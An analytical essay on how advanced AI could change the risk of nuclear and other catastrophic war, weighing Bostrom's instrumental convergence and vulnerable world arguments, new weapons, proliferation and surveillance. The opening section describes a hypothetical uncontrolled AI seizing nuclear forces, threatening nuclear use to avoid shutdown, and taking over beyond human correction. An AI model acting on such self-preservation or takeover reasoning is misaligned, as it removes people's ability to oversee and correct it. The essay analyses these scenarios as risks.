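Bostrom's well-known instrumental convergence argument in *Superintelligence* is that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Staying in operation, preserving its goals and acquiring resources would help a system achieve almost any final goal.

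If the argument is right, an uncontrolled AI would have reason to fear nuclear weapons, and to disable them or take them away from humans, since they are among the few things that could destroy its data centres and power supplies on a large scale. While it still depended on human-run factories and power stations, it would also have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war between states, because the war could destroy what it needed.

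An AI system that expected humans to shut it down might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or accept a war that it thought it could survive. But a system capable enough to take control of nuclear forces would probably have less destructive ways to get what it wanted, so it would have less reason to use the weapons.

These claims about incentives assume an AI that makes long-term plans. A system without stable goals might start a war through confusion. Several uncontrolled systems might compete as states do now, and if the argument from backups is right, some could tolerate enormous losses.

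Governments could also cause a nuclear war while trying to regain control from an AI. If the data centres running the AI were in a rival's territory, a government might attack them, and the rival might not believe the attacker's explanation. Nuclear risk could therefore rise sharply before an AI takeover ended it.

People would still be unsafe if an AI took over and kept the peace, because they would survive only as long as that suited the AI's goals, which they could not correct. Even if the AI treated them well, they would have no way to object if it stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war over the rest of the century is 20% if humans stay in control, and that there is a 30% chance they lose control early, after which no nuclear war happens. The overall chance of nuclear war falls from 20% to 14%, but if losing control is also a catastrophe, the chance of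 either catastrophe rises to 44%.

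## New weapons and easier access to nuclear weapons

If AI led to other weapons that could kill as many people as nuclear ones, the risk of nuclear war could fall without making anyone safer. The main reason to expect such weapons comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade if nobody agrees to slow it down. Between 1925 and the 1980s, nuclear weapons increased the explosive power of the world's arsenals ten-thousandfold. The next surge in technology might bring new biological weapons, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that build objects atom by atom. They expect the annual risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly and stay high for many years. They base this on general trends, and the evidence for particular weapons varies a great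 deal.

New weapons could replace nuclear ones, or they could make nuclear war more likely by threatening nuclear arsenals and leaving the states that own them few options. AI could also make nuclear weapons easier to build.

### Weapons that could replace nuclear ones

A weapon can replace nuclear weapons on the battlefield without replacing them as a deterrent. Accurate drones might stop the kind of tank invasion that NATO once planned to stop with small nuclear weapons. To replace a nuclear deterrent, a weapon would have to let its owner devastate an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army, the ability that Schelling thought made nuclear weapons revolutionary. It would also have to survive a surprise attack, and its owner would have to convince the enemy that it worked.

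Of the new weapons, drones have the best record in war. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon credits them with helping Ukraine slow Russian advances and helping Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. But these were battlefield successes, and no country has used drones to cause damage close to that of a nuclear attack on a city.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They allow a space of 4 by 4 by 2 cm for each drone but count it as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. At the correct volume, 8 billion drones would take up 256,000 cubic metres and only just fit in their example hangar, which holds about 260,000. Delivering the drones would be harder than storing them, because a beetle-sized drone carries so little energy that somebody would have to bring it close to its victims, and it would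 then have to find them indoors. Drone swarms are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. If that continues, larger drones could eventually threaten whole populations.

Biological weapons could kill more people than nuclear ones, but they make a poor deterrent because they act slowly and the disease could spread to the attacker's own population. An international treaty also bans them, so a state cannot openly threaten to use them. Fearon adds that fear of retaliation in kind may have kept states from using them, though he finds no consensus on why armies have used them so little. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was building the biggest nuclear arsenal in history, which suggests that states acquire biological weapons in addition to nuclear ones, not as a replacement.

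The case for space weapons as a substitute is the weakest. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional ones, such as heavy projectiles dropped on a target. An object in low orbit travels at about 7.5 km per second, so each kilogram carries:

½ × 7,500² ≈ 28 million joules

Each kilogram of projectile carries nearly seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Matching the Hiroshima bomb, which exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, would take more than 2,200 tonnes of projectiles, even if they lost no energy to the air. Such weapons might destroy a bunker, but they could not replace a nuclear arsenal unless launching enormous loads became routine.

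Even if new weapons only partly replace nuclear weapons, they could lower the risk of nuclear war while raising the overall risk of catastrophic war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the great powers have a 0.5% chance of going to war each year and 40% of such wars would turn nuclear, which makes the annual risk of nuclear war 0.2%. If new weapons cut the nuclear share to 20%, that risk falls to 0.1%. But if another 30% of the wars would involve a different weapon that killed as many people, the annual risk of a catastrophic war rises from 0.2% to 0.25%.

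Fearon is less worried about new ways for states to harm each other's populations from a distance, because he thinks they would add to existing mutual vulnerability. This is persuasive for weapons that leave no doubt about who used them. But Generous and colleagues point out that AI could also lead to weapons that are very hard to trace, including biological weapons with a long delay before symptoms appear. A state that expects never to be identified has little reason to fear retaliation.

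### How new weapons could provoke nuclear use

Strategists use "entanglement" for links between nuclear and conventional forces that can turn an attack on one into an attack on the other. The same satellite may guide conventional bombs and warn of nuclear attack, and the same kind of truck may carry nuclear or conventional missiles. An attacker that shoots down such satellites to win a conventional war could therefore make its enemy think a nuclear strike is coming.

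Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 damaged nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is somewhat reassuring, but Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. A country whose whole arsenal was on trucks and aircraft would have had much more reason to panic.

Governments have also said they might answer such attacks with nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 said the United States might consider doing so after a significant non-nuclear attack on its population, infrastructure, nuclear forces or warning systems. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 includes a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. These statements are partly meant to deter enemies, so they are imperfect evidence of what a leader would do.

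The most dangerous case may be a nuclear state that is losing a conventional war and has no other way to stop the enemy. In Fearon's auction, it could still bid by using one or two nuclear weapons. Suppose it thinks this has a chance s of making the enemy stop and a chance e of leading to all-out nuclear war. Otherwise, it loses anyway. If all-out nuclear war would be r times as bad for its leader as defeat, using the weapons looks better than losing when:

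e < s / (r − 1)

The table assumes a 40% chance that limited nuclear use would stop the enemy.

| How bad the leader thinks all-out nuclear war would be | Largest risk of it that the leader would accept |
|---|---|
| As bad as defeat | Any risk |
| Twice as bad | 40% |
| Five times as bad | 10% |
| 21 times as bad | 2% |

A dictator who expects the invaders to kill him is close to the top row, and a government about to lose a distant island is close to the bottom row. In 2022, Russia retreated from Kharkiv and Kherson without using nuclear weapons, but those defeats did not threaten to bring down its government. New conventional weapons are therefore most likely to cause nuclear war if they let an attacker conquer a nuclear state quickly.

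An attacker could reduce this danger by limiting its aims and making them clear. That would be harder if an automated army advanced so fast that the losing government had only hours to work out where the army would stop.

Generous and colleagues suggest that states might also go to war more readily if machines did most of the fighting, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. If there were more conventional wars, nuclear states would more often be at risk of losing one. They also ask whether the United States would strike first if China were about to use a new AI-designed weapon against Taiwan, but do not answer the question.

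Untraceable weapons, like smuggled bombs, could also lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country. Suppose a pandemic kills millions of people, and the victim's intelligence agencies think there is a 60% chance that a particular rival released it. If the government retaliates, there is a 40% chance that it will start a nuclear war with a country that did nothing.

### Whether AI would make nuclear weapons cheaper

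AI could help a country design a nuclear weapon, but the main obstacle is obtaining the fissile material. Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a bomb-maker needs a few kilograms of either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making either one is hard and costs a great deal. Suppose this material accounts for 80% of the cost of a first bomb. If AI made everything else ten times cheaper, the total would fall by only 18%. If automated industry also made the material ten times cheaper, the total would fall by 90%. The effect on proliferation therefore depends much more on whether automated industry makes fissile material cheaper to produce than on whether AI gives technical advice.

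Controls on fissile material work regardless of what a bomb-maker knows. Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let inspectors account for their nuclear material. Supplier countries restrict sales of the equipment used to make it, governments guard their stocks, and intelligence agencies look for secret plants. These controls did not stop North Korea, but they have worked much better against small groups. According to Bostrom, no non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon.

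Advanced manufacturing could weaken these controls. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble objects by guiding individual molecules, could produce the other weapons on their list. It could not make plutonium out of ordinary materials, because rearranging atoms does not turn one element into another. But it might make the plants that produce fissile material cheaper, as well as smaller and so harder to find.

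Bostrom also worries about better ways to enrich uranium. Any method that used less energy or space would remove an important barrier to proliferation, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He would therefore discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. A ban on such research would be harder to maintain if AI systems could do it in many places at once.

AI might do more to increase the demand for nuclear weapons than to cut their cost. A country whose neighbour has an AI-run army it cannot match may see a nuclear arsenal as its only reliable protection against invasion. North Korea's survival is a precedent. The countries most likely to respond this way include rich ones with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and South Korea, which could probably build a bomb without help from AI. Controls on nuclear material would give other governments some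 warning, but stopping these countries would depend mostly on whether their allies could still protect them.

### Small groups with weapons of mass destruction

Fearon thinks that the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups is more dangerous than one great power using AI to dominate the others. A dominant power would still face nuclear deterrence, while a terrorist may have no territory to threaten and may not care about surviving. Fearon says that if AI let people everywhere make and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, obviously more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

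The number of people with access matters so much because even a very rare motive becomes common in a large enough population. If N people could carry out an attack and each has a chance p of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p is one in a million.

| People able to attack | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
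| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% |

Most attempts would probably fail. Fearon notes that even a group that learned how to make a biological or chemical weapon would face separate problems producing and delivering it on a large scale, and would be more likely to get caught while trying. He worries most about diseases that spread by themselves, because the attacker would not need to deliver much. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues judged that AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten the survival of society, but warned that this might reflect only the technology of the time.

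AI-assisted biological weapons would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually worked together to limit nuclear proliferation, and Fearon thinks the United States and China might have a similar interest in keeping AI-assisted biological weapons away from terrorists. However, biology has no equivalent of plutonium that inspectors could count, and medicine and agriculture benefit enormously when many scientists have access to the same tools that could help make these weapons.

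Generous and colleagues consider stockpiling countermeasures, building safeguards into AI models, and trying harder to stop people from obtaining weapons, but find none of these satisfactory. Governments are reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear, users can often get around a model's safeguards, and no country can control what others release.

Fearon's ranking is convincing about catastrophes in general, but it is much less informative about nuclear war. He thinks AI might begin to give more people access to nuclear weapons, or "at least radiological" ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Controls on fissile material should make nuclear weapons the slowest to spread. Small groups would therefore mostly add to non-nuclear risk, unless one group's attack provoked a nuclear state to retaliate against another nuclear state.

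### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed.

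At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes", an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city. Real bombs are much harder to make, and he also considers a middle case in which five semi-skilled people could build a small one in a year. He thinks most cities might survive this. But if the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The comparison supports Fearon's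 emphasis on biology, because only one attack would have to succeed.

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" example, the danger comes from ordinary governments with strong incentives to attack. He imagines that submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. Mutual fear could then start a war that neither side wanted. In reality, the superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s, about twenty years after the first bomb. If AI made weapons research ten times faster, a similar period of insecurity could shrink to about two years, but only if both sides could build secure forces that quickly.

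Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much against "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that are easy to make. He has little idea how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, halving the number of such people is a reduction of only 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which lowers the chance of devastation by about 7.5 percentage points (0.3 / 4).

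He therefore considers surveillance strong enough to stop almost every attack in advance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and human officers check what it finds. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. The system would have to exist before the dangerous discovery, because there might be only hours or days to respond.

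False alarms would be a serious problem. If one person in a million were planning an attack, there would be about 8,000 plotters in the world. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Human officers could clear most of them, but a frightened government might arrest them first.

Surveillance of citizens would not solve the problem of a safe first strike, because governments would be the attackers. Bostrom thinks it could make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their populations. He proposes a global authority that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and submit to inspections. Alternatively, the authority could keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. One dominant superpower could also enforce such rules. The Cold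 War gives little reason to expect voluntary agreement, because both superpowers understood the danger for decades and still kept most of their weapons.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that these measures would be worth their dangers. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology took over a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible.

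In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises the idea. He has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, and he quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that people working alone cannot kill more people today than they could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This is good evidence against a steady increase but weaker evidence against a sudden one, because a chart of deaths from past attacks would look flat until the first group released a new pandemic.

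Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law", because planning around unlikely disasters can lead to harmful policies. There are also extreme scenarios in which stronger government causes the disaster. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of stronger government as well as new benefits. This criticism seems fair, since Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides.

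In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects to treating invention as a random draw. Technologies depend on earlier ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards dangerous inventions and avoid them. But such a map could also show attackers where to look. Bostrom describes the same difficulty in his story of easy nukes, where the physicist Leo Szilard cannot explain why his colleagues should keep quiet without spreading the secret.

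Ćirković also argues that oppressive surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how common it would be. If surveillance stopped 99% of attacks but doubled the number of people who wanted to attack, there would still be 98% fewer successful attacks than without it. But if a single release of a disease were enough to cause a catastrophe, even a few extra attempts could matter.

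### Which risks to count

Forecasts of nuclear war, great-power war and human extinction measure different things, and advanced AI could push them in different directions.

| What happens after AI arrives | Great-power war | Nuclear war | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons replace nuclear ones in war plans | Could rise | Falls | Could rise |
| Several smaller states build nuclear weapons | Little change | Rises | Little change |
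| Small groups can start deadly pandemics | Little change | Could rise through mistaken retaliation | Rises |
| An uncontrolled AI keeps the peace but later kills everyone | Falls | Falls | Rises |

Larger arsenals could also raise the risk of extinction even if nuclear war became less likely. If better communication halved the chance of nuclear war, but such a war became ten times as likely to end humanity, the risk of extinction from nuclear war would be five times as high.

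The threshold for a catastrophe also matters here, as it did in the surveys of nuclear risk. Bostrom counts an event as devastating civilisation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people) or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. A nuclear war that killed 50 million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not meet the first condition and might not meet the second.

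These forecasts also cannot be added together, because one war can belong to several categories. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a great-power war that kills a tenth of humanity, a 4% chance of a nuclear war that kills as many, and a 3% chance of a war that is both. The chance of at least one such war is then 6%, not the 9% you would get by adding the first two figures. Neither forecast would include a pandemic started by a small group.
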